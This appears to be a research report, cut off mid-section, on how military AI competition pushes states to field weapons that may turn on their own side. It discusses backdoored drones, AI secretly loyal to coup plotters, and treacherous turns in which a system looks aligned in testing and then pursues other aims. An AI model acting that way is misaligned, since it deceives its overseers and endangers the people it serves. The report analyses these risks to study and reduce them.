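# Military AI competition and the risk that intelligent weapons turn against their own side

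## Intelligent weapons and what it means for them to turn on their own side

An intelligent weapon is a weapon, swarm or command system whose software selects its actions or targets. That software is often trained on data rather than written rule by rule. Simple forms have existed for decades. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite Second World War torpedoes that homed on sound, and the last-defence anti-missile guns that dozens of countries have run autonomously on their warships for years. Newer systems handle far more of the fighting, and governments now build institutions around them. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

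In this report, an intelligent weapon turns on its own side whenever its force or influence falls on the state and armed forces that field it, or on their allies. The cause may be an error, interference by someone else, or an unintended aim that the software learned in training. These causes have little in common except whom they harm, and distinguishing them requires some idea of what happens inside the weapon before it fires.

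### From sensing to firing

In military writing, the kill chain is the sequence of identifying a target, tracking it and engaging it. On a drone with a camera, for example, software compares each image with what it has learned about how tanks look and produces a label with a score. It follows the labelled shape from frame to frame while the drone closes in. Then a person or the software commits to the attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before it engages. With a human "on the loop", it engages without waiting for approval, but a supervisor watches and can call off the attack. With no human in or on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

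Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Pentagon's roughly parallel categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", in the words of Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the later version, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days; the wording here is from 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed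 definition, and that the American definitions depend on the human operator's role, not the machine's sophistication.

Anduril, an American defence company, makes drones called Altius that can carry out an entire mission by themselves. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still had to make the final call on each target, so the company's customers run a drone capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous weapon. The capability probably matters more than the category for the risk of turning, because anyone who seized such a drone would have no reason to follow its owners' rules.

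Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, argued that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late to rely on that person, according to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018). Approval could become a formality if operators face too much data. MINT Research's 2026 literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, cites a 2025 paper on superintelligence and strategy in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect overloaded operators to click "accept" again and again.

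Trained software makes all of this harder to check. An engineer who writes rules for a radar-hunting drone can list the signals it should attack, and a colleague can read the list. When engineers train a model to recognize tanks, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over many examples until its answers match the right ones, and no line in the result states what a tank is. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) warns that even a model's designers may not know which factors drive its decisions, and that those decisions shift as developers update the data and the model. A successful test of one version is therefore only partial evidence of how the next will behave. Maas and colleagues add that machine-learning systems often achieve their stated goal in ways their makers did not intend, some of them hazardous. In practice, the makers learn what a trained weapon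 will do by testing it, and a battle will contain situations they never tested.

### The layers of military AI

Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, places autonomous weapons on the lowest layer of military AI and suggests that they may be its safest part. This layer includes drones, which get most of the attention.

The best-known weapon of this kind is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it). Russia deployed it in February 2025. Just Security describes it as reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even when jamming cuts the radio link. Experts do not quite agree on how far to believe this. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has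 yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is the closest. Similarly, some analysts regard the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an early autonomous attacker, but its manufacturer rejects that reading.

In a swarm, software also divides the work among many machines. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets and coordinate as hunter-killer teams under a single human operator when linked through the company's Lattice platform. This description comes partly from Anduril, which has an interest in how autonomous its products sound.

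The next layer is software for target and intelligence analysis, which sifts sensor data and shows people possible targets but does not fire weapons. The American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March 2026. Above that layer is battle planning and management, for which CSIS cites Ukraine's Delta. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now merges feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, helps units tell friend from foe, and keeps aircraft out of each other's way in a force that flies around 400 types of drone. In a typical Ukrainian strike, human commanders still decide whether to engage. The American company Scale AI has described a further stage, "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions.

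Cyber agents also belong in the stack, though they have no body. The 2025 example is more a class of system than a named product. Dubber and Lazar, whose paper MINT Research reviews, describe military AI agents that would plan and run cyber operations from start to finish, copy themselves across compromised devices, and reassemble after defenders remove a part. They argue that AI already supports every stage of such an operation and that the stages only need to be joined. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version of the American directive exempted cyber weapons from its special review.

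The definition of turning includes "influence" because of the upper layers. An analysis system that lists a friendly column as hostile has turned, even though it carries no explosive, because other weapons and the people who trust it will do the damage. CSIS makes a related legal argument that the Pentagon should count software that commands drones as a weapon system, since it can select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense.

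### Three causes of turning

The useful way to divide cases of turning is to ask who, if anyone, is directing the weapon when it strikes its own side.

In a case of mistaken identity, the weapon is still under its owners' direction and still serves their purpose of destroying the enemy. It misidentifies their own forces as the enemy, and nobody has chosen the victims. Soldiers call this fratricide, a term older than computers.

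In a takeover, another party directs the weapon. An enemy may break into it, or a supplier may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The other party can also come from inside the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in a 2025 paper on coups, describe how a small group could seize power with AI systems secretly loyal to it alone. These systems would replace human supporters, who might defect. To cover such cases, "own side" has to mean the state under its lawful chain of command. Otherwise, a general who used the army's drones to attack parliament would count as the drones' own side.

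The remaining cause is an aim of the system's own, with no human directing the weapon. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when its learned aims differ from those its makers intended. For AI in general, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where a person intends the harm, from misalignment, where harm occurs despite good intentions.

American policy covered most of this early. The 2012 directive listed causes of failure that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. These included human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy cyber attack and infiltration of the supply chain. All of them fall under mistake or takeover, and the list does not include a weapon with aims of its own.

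Real cases will not always fit into a single category. An enemy who paints false markings on a truck causes a mistake without taking control of the drone, but one who can choose which truck the drone hits is close to directing it. Grey and Segerie observe that misuse can cause misalignment by corrupting the training process. An attacker could in this way leave a weapon with aims that neither side chose.

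A traitor system is a weapon that appears to serve its own side while it serves another party or aims of its own. This is a narrower category than weapons that have turned, which also includes weapons that attack their own side by mistake. A mistaken weapon has no other party or aim to serve, and it goes back to fighting the enemy if its owners correct its picture of the battlefield. Both takeovers and misaligned aims can produce traitor systems. A backdoored drone will pass every inspection until the signal arrives. Grey and Segerie describe the misaligned version, which the field calls a treacherous turn, as a system that appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is in use with sufficient capability. Neither cause always produces a traitor system. A hijacker who seizes a drone in flight and crashes it into its own base a minute later has turned it openly, and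 a misaligned system may misbehave in its first trial.

The distinction between mistakes and betrayal matters most for testing. Trials tend to reveal mistakes, at least if the trials resemble the war. But testers should expect good behaviour from both a sound weapon and a traitor system, so trials do much less to tell those two apart.

Loss of control is the state in which those responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. It differs from the ideas above, although people often use the term for all of them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reserve the term for a general-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain, which would leave out a simple armed drone. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability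 to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They break its working part into a loop of sensing, decision and intervention. A commander with a drone in the air therefore has control only if they can see what it is doing, judge whether to stop it, and use a channel that carries the order in time.

Chin and colleagues also stress that control comes in degrees and is always held by a particular party. A hijacked drone is out of its owner's control but firmly under the hijacker's. A weapon can also turn on its own side without any loss of control. For example, a drone may fire on a friendly vehicle when its supervisor could have stopped it but trusted the label on the screen. Conversely, a drone that stops responding and drifts into an empty field is out of control but has not turned on its own side.

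### How the idea developed

Novelists wrote about this subject well before strategists did. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem in which the arms race ends with two automated headquarters, each requiring more and more data and authority, until neither side can risk the delay of involving a parliament.

The warning entered defence policy through *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Strategists had mostly studied what an enemy might do with a new weapon, but Danzig focused on how its owner might fail to control it. The report predicted accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", roughly meaning behaviour that arises when complex systems interact, and concluded that on a number of occasions the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". Danzig based this forecast on analogies with nuclear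 weapons, aviation and digital systems, and conceded that nobody can reliably estimate the size of the risk.

Turchin and Denkenberger, writing the same year, added the case of a weapon with its own aims. They rank a self-improving AI's owners or creators first among its likely enemies, because those people can switch it off, though they think the AI might turn on them only after long cooperation. They also argue that AI used for strategic planning, nuclear early warning or weapons design could fail catastrophically without any self-improvement. In their view, the film villain Skynet had become such an embarrassing example that safety researchers underrated the danger of powerful but ordinary military AI. Their argument is conceptual and depends on the large assumption that the AI's goals are unbounded or at least span the globe. An AI with a small, finite task would have much less reason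 to treat its owners as obstacles.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) quotes Danzig and mentions that cyberattacks could hijack AI weapons. It also explains why leaders who understand the danger might go ahead anyway. A state that expects to lose a war without such weapons may accept a real chance of losing control of them. This explanation added rivalry between states to engineering as a source of the risk.

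Hendrycks and colleagues record no case of a fielded weapon deliberately betraying its own side, and none appears to be on the public record. Even their fictional scenario of automated war begins with a malfunction, when a system detects a nonexistent attack. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because weapons built around trained software have seen few years of combat, armed forces do not publish all their failures, and a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered would leave nothing to report.

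## How competition leads states to field weapons they cannot fully control

A government can know that its weapons might turn on it and still field them early. Its safety margin, meaning the testing, limits and delay it accepts to make a weapon more controllable, can put it at a military disadvantage. During six more months of trials, a rival may have swarms that the government lacks. Requiring a person to approve every strike makes each drone slower than one without that rule. The government can accept these disadvantages if it trusts the rival to take its time too. If it suspects the rival of hurrying, the same six months seem much riskier, so it shortens the trials. The rival notices or simply expects this and shortens its own, though neither government has changed its mind about the danger of the weapons.

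Researchers have used formal models to try to work out where this trimming stops. The models are crude, but they separate factors that discussions of "racing" tend to conflate, such as how far ahead one side is and how much each side fears the other's success.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). They designed it for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but think it also applies to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

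Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score as much as losing the same amount of capability. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

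If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount d, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − d, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower does better by undercutting if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If d/e exceeds 1, the leader can choose total safety.

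With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it stayed behind (0.4 × 0.5). With the same lead and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Both teams know these odds, and the leader accepts them because the follower would overtake it if it were more careful.

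There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Appetite for risk alone could not explain the choices. However, a laboratory game differs greatly from a defence ministry, where thousands of people share the decision and the losses are real.

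The model's main weakness as an account of weapons is that it assumes one team wins once, and the whole outcome depends on how careful that team was when it won. States field drones in batches, patch them, and can withdraw a bad design, so a state that starts with a thin safety margin may widen it later. The numbers above are best read as showing the direction in which lead and enmity affect safety, and how large their effects can be even when nobody is mistaken about the risk.

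### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. Each team's capability is a random draw between zero and some maximum, and a high maximum means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over the possible draws:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 |
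|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team that cannot tell whether cutting a corner would decide the race cuts fewer. When teams know both capabilities, a close race becomes very dangerous, because the leader can take only a few precautions without losing its lead. Knowing both capabilities is the most dangerous condition in the first column's race, which is bitter and depends heavily on skill. In the second column's milder race, where skill counts for little, it is worse for each team to know only its own capability, since a team that knows it is weak will take greater risks.

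Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster too. In the first column's race, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. The exception is a race where skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that race, adding teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so their result does not mean that states should hide their weapons programmes from each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are probably compatible. Knowing a rival's position tells a team when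 to gamble in a single race, but in a long competition each side needs to see that the other is still holding back. Military rivalry looks more like the long competition, at least in peacetime.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing continues endlessly if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. If weapons turn on their own side only rarely, the danger may not be frightening enough to slow anyone down.

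### When safer technology does not lower the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making the weapons safer can backfire, even if it means states give up less control for the sake of speed.

In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each starts at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a version one level lower. Deploying the lower version makes it less likely to win the competition but also less likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so a state can gain by waiting, which it cannot do in the earlier model.

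Making the most powerful version of a weapon safer lowers the overall risk if states behave as before, but they may start using a version that was previously too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. When the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20% per use, both states can settle on waiting, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only a weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys and the laggard waits. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk per use from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore moves the two states from caution to an all-out race, and the total risk of disaster rises.

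Larger safety improvements do help. Past a certain point, the states are already deploying everything they have and cannot become more reckless, so each further gain in safety lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Even modest safety research may therefore help bitter rivals, while less hostile ones could need a large advance before they see any benefit.

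For an intelligent weapon, the equivalent might be software that gets better at telling friendly vehicles from hostile ones. If commanders respond by releasing drones where the two armies are mixed together, which they would have avoided before, some or all of the gain disappears. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in a real force, and it cannot be calculated from the model.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model about close races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tie between teams that know each other's capabilities is the worst case, because neither has a lead it can give up for the sake of safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind or faces only a moderate adversary leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy neglects safety to gamble for advantage, and the shared risk falls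 if it draws level. This disagreement matters for policies such as American limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Widening the lead improves safety in the first model, but in the second, keeping a capable and hostile rival slightly behind could be the most dangerous option. Which model applies depends on how close the rival is and how much it fears losing, and governments tend to be bad at judging both.

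### Superiority deters attacks but not accidents

These models assume that winning is valuable and examine how much risk states will accept to win. Danzig questions how much security winning provides. In the executive summary of *Technology Roulette*, his 2018 report for CNAS, the former US Navy secretary accepts the usual argument that military superiority deters attack, because a hostile government that expects to lose will not attack. But deterrence works on people who weigh consequences, and nobody decides to cause an accident. Having the strongest air force in the world does not stop a country's own drone from mistaking a friendly convoy for an enemy one and attacking it.

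Danzig then argues that states should expect the pursuit of superiority to make accidents more common. New and opaque systems fail in ways their owners have not seen before. Rivals soon copy these systems, and some will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. The systems also interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems.

Testing cannot close the gap as it might for a civilian product. Danzig told Breaking Defense that companies can test self-driving cars on public roads, but armed forces cannot reproduce what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise them. The software will therefore encounter some tactics for the first time in battle. He also thought nuclear weapons were easier to control, because they cannot copy themselves or change their own code. They also play no part in deciding whether they are used,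 whereas commanders use computers to make that kind of decision.

A state could sensibly accept more accidents in return for fewer attacks, so military superiority may still be worth pursuing. Danzig does not say how many accidents would be too many. His argument does undermine one common defence of racing, that whoever gets ahead can relax. The leader has the newest and least understood weapons, so it may face the largest risk of losing control of them.

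### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the extreme case, a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They start from the racers' own assumptions that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that states are well informed and put their survival first.

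Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, racing is self-defeating. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's existence. The assumption that the advantage would be decisive also implies that losing control is more likely. A gradual advantage would not be decisive, because rivals would keep pace or intervene, so the advantage has to arrive in a sudden leap. Such a leap would leave engineers the least time to develop new methods of control, and a race pulls researchers away from control and towards capability. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals might attack before the project is complete, and that whoever commands the finished system could use it to dominate their own country.

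Their paper also explains why a rational state might still build a superintelligence it could lose control of. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which they consider equally bad for the United States. They will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%, even though losing control could mean the end of humanity.

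Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The payoffs are invented, and so is the threshold, but the argument depends on their ordering: winning the race alone is worth much less than having no race.

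Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) They think that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits, and that one side's decision to race makes the other side more likely to race. If they are right about the second point, the 20% in the example above depends partly on American conduct, not only on China.

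*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Those willing to abandon safety may develop it first. If the race favours them, there is limited comfort in knowing that two careful governments would face a trust dilemma.

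The full trap probably does not apply to a drone swarm. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI spreads gradually, rivals could keep rough military parity, and a state with a modest edge in drones does not own something that can defeat its whole army. But a weaker version does apply. The more damage a weapon can do to a well-defended enemy, the more it can do to its owner if it turns, except where the owner has kept some protection, such as a working recall link (the channel for calling back or disabling a weapon after launch). States compete to make their weapons more damaging and have less reason to advertise work on protecting themselves from those weapons.

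### The Pentagon's choice of speed

The trade-off between speed and control is rarely as explicit in official documents as it is in the models. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, comes close in the AI strategy it issued on January 9. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the strategy as one of three memoranda from that day. Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

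Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that his department should regard moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define the term, which an AI researcher would take to mean systems whose learned aims differ somewhat from the intended ones, but which a Pentagon official might take to mean offices and programmes that have not yet agreed with one another. The surrounding sentences, about cycle times and adoption rates, do not settle which he meant. On either reading, he decided in advance that slowness was the greater danger for military AI in general, without distinguishing between a tool that drafts reports and one that helps choose targets.

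One project in the memorandum, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge is to find and scale up new ways of fighting with AI, and Open Arsenal is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

Several of the orders directly affect the safety margin. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Testing one version of a trained model gives only partial evidence about the next, so a 30-day cycle gives testers a new model to evaluate about as fast as they can finish testing the last one. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, which would seem to include much of the department's own policy on testing. Officials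 must also weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth called for the removal of "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. The wording on testing is ambiguous. It could mean that testing slows fielding, or that something is delaying testing, as with data sharing and hiring, and that tests should happen sooner. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the first reading but does not rule out the second.

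Hegseth expects units to try out AI in the field and report back within days, with updates to follow. This may well expose faults that a slow laboratory trial would miss. It should work best for mistakes, since someone will eventually see a drone confuse two kinds of truck, but it offers much less protection against a system that turns against its own side. Reports to senior officials may not reveal a problem either, because the unclassified text requires metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact and the "objectivity" of models, but not for how often systems fail or how quickly an operator can stop them.

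The memorandum also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI services, a demand that was central to the Pentagon's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

This evidence gives the race models some support but does not confirm them. Hegseth justifies a smaller safety margin by pointing to rivals, which fits the models. But he also wrote that the United States was already ahead and should build on its lead, and in the simplest model, a state with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. Either he thinks the lead is small compared with the stakes, or he wants a larger lead for its own sake, which the models do not cover.

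### What Chinese leaders have written

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan warned that states are fielding autonomous unmanned platforms faster, that intelligent command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

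So Western researchers are not alone in fearing a loss of control. But the essay does not recommend slowing down. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but also wants room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting distrust makes it hard to cooperate on controlling military AI. The essay proposes that states build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, before turning to weapons. This is like the position of a player in the race models who sees the danger, thinks the other side is causing it, and continues to compete.

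It is unclear how far the essay represents policy. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but also that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. *Qiushi* is a Party journal, not a military one, and the essay is about global governance, so it is weak evidence of how the People's Liberation Army weighs speed against control when it buys drones.

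Xi Jinping made a milder version of the same point in July, when he called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), where the American research institute MIRI compiled quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate and so had no reason to include less encouraging ones. In November, Donald Trump said after meeting Xi that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

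Both governments have publicly acknowledged that control could fail, or at least that it will be imperfect. The American memorandum treats this as a risk worth taking. The Chinese essay treats it as a problem for everyone to solve together, preferably after the United States has changed its behaviour. Neither response requires either state to accept a delay unilaterally.

### Whether this is an arms race

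Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI competition was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals who increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small to qualify.

The evidence has since changed. Hegseth's memorandum uses the phrase "AI arms race" and promises "substantial resources" for computing. It also shows that defence budgets are a poor measure of the competition, because Hegseth plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI, almost none of which counts as military spending. Unlike a navy in 1910, which had to pay for its own battleships, an army in 2026 can obtain a frontier model that somebody else paid to develop.

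Scharre warned that belief in an arms race could itself lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In the models, too, a team cuts safety because of what it expects its rival to do, whether or not that expectation is correct. The risk that weapons turn on their own side therefore depends less on whether an arms race exists than on whether officials act as if one does, and officials in Washington, at least, have said in writing that they do.

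Another objection is that commanders will refuse unreliable weapons, because they do not want equipment that might kill their own soldiers, and that competition will reward the side whose weapons work. There is a good deal of truth in this. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally, whoever causes it. Suppose instead that a weapon that turns on its own side harms only the state that fielded it and leaves the rival as well off as if it had won. The follower then has much less reason to undercut the leader on safety, because it gains whenever the leader fails. With these payoffs, the leader can keep a safety level of up to (1 + d)/(1 + e). For a lead (d) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, this is 0.8, so the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%. With an enmity of 1, it drops from 80% to 40%.

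Competition should therefore reduce the safety margin less when a disaster harms only the state that caused it than when every state shares the harm. It still reduces the margin somewhat, and a state in this version of the race accepts a substantial chance of disaster even though it would bear all the harm itself.

The objection also assumes that commanders know how reliable a weapon is. Lin (2026), a study of why the American armed forces are too optimistic about new technology, gives several reasons to doubt this. People underestimate how long projects will take and notice the evidence that supports what they already believe. The services compete with each other for money, and programme managers who need funding have an incentive to misrepresent what their systems can do. A "can-do" culture makes it awkward to object. By the time a weapon reaches a commander, the paperwork may no longer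 include the doubts about it. Combat experience will correct some of this, but only for failures frequent enough for soldiers to notice a pattern. A weapon that turned on its own side after a thousand successful engagements would already have a reputation for reliability.

Some military writers regard caution itself as the danger. Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College have argued for empowered military AI. The general argument for delegating more to machines is that a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and losing a battle also kills soldiers the safety margin was meant to protect. In some settings this is clearly right. A warship's last-defence gun has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so waiting for approval could sink the ship. The gun also poses little risk to friendly forces, because it fires at fast objects heading straight for the ship, and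 these are rarely friendly. A swarm searching for targets over a contested town has more friendly forces nearby and usually more time, so the case for speed is weaker, but competition pushes states to reduce the safety margin in both settings.

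## Weapons that mistake their own side for the enemy

Mistaken identity is the best-documented reason that weapons attack their own side. Most of the evidence comes from weapons far simpler than an autonomous swarm, and official investigators have reconstructed some cases almost second by second. None required disloyalty, and in one of the deadliest, the crew followed its rules.

### How a weapon tells friend from foe

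An air-defence system usually starts identifying an aircraft by sending it a coded radio signal, and a transponder on board replies with its own code. This is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't reliably show that it is hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* points out that a transponder that is broken or accidentally switched off could be enough to cause a shootdown. The air-defence system may also lack the right codes.

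The system's software also compares the object's speed, height and direction with the profiles of known threats. A profile broad enough to cover every kind of missile will sometimes fit a friendly jet coming in to land. According to MIT Technology Review, the American Patriot system displays its conclusions to operators as icons, and an icon gives the crew little idea of how uncertain the classification was.

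A drone with a camera relies mainly on the image, which is harder to interpret on the ground than in the air. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, contrasts the open sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and people trying to look like something else. Even software that correctly recognises a type of vehicle may not be able to identify which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both entered their war with Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72.

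Armed forces therefore also use data links to share each unit's picture of the battle, and agree on routes and heights for friendly aircraft. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army briefing concluded that electronic identification had "low reliability" and urged more use of such procedures, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### Two torpedoes and an anti-aircraft gun

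Some weapons have hit their own side without identifying anything. The torpedo that sank the American submarine USS Tang had no software and could not seek out a ship. It steered by gyroscope along a course that Tang's crew had set, so its own side was safe only if it held that course.

On 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang was in the Formosa Strait, preparing to fire its last two torpedoes at a crippled Japanese transport. *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a U.S. Navy war damage report, describes how the crew withdrew and spent about an hour checking both torpedoes, including the gyroscopes and the steering. The first torpedo ran straight, but the second curved sharply left as it left the tube. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo struck it near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Nine men survived and 78 died. The warhead did not arm until the torpedo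 had run about 200 yards, which gives some protection against an explosion at the tube but does not protect against a torpedo that circles back.

USS Tullibee had probably sunk in the same way on 26 March that year, north of Palau. She fired two torpedoes at a transport, and an explosion shook her a minute or two later. The Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* relies on the account of the only survivor from her crew of 80, who knew where the enemy escorts were and was sure that one of her own torpedoes had come back.

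In both cases the steering was automatic, and nobody could correct or recall a torpedo after launch. Tang's crew had already taken the precautions they could before firing. The remaining remedy was to change the design, and the Navy was developing a device to prevent circular runs when it wrote its report.

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a computer-assisted 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers. The South African authorities later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, although early press accounts suspected the software and people often cite it as a case of a robot running amok. The gun had not mistaken the soldiers for aircraft, so the accident is weak evidence about automated targeting. Its motors could aim and fire it faster than the people nearby could react, and a physical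 stop on how far the barrels could turn would probably have protected them whatever the cause.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

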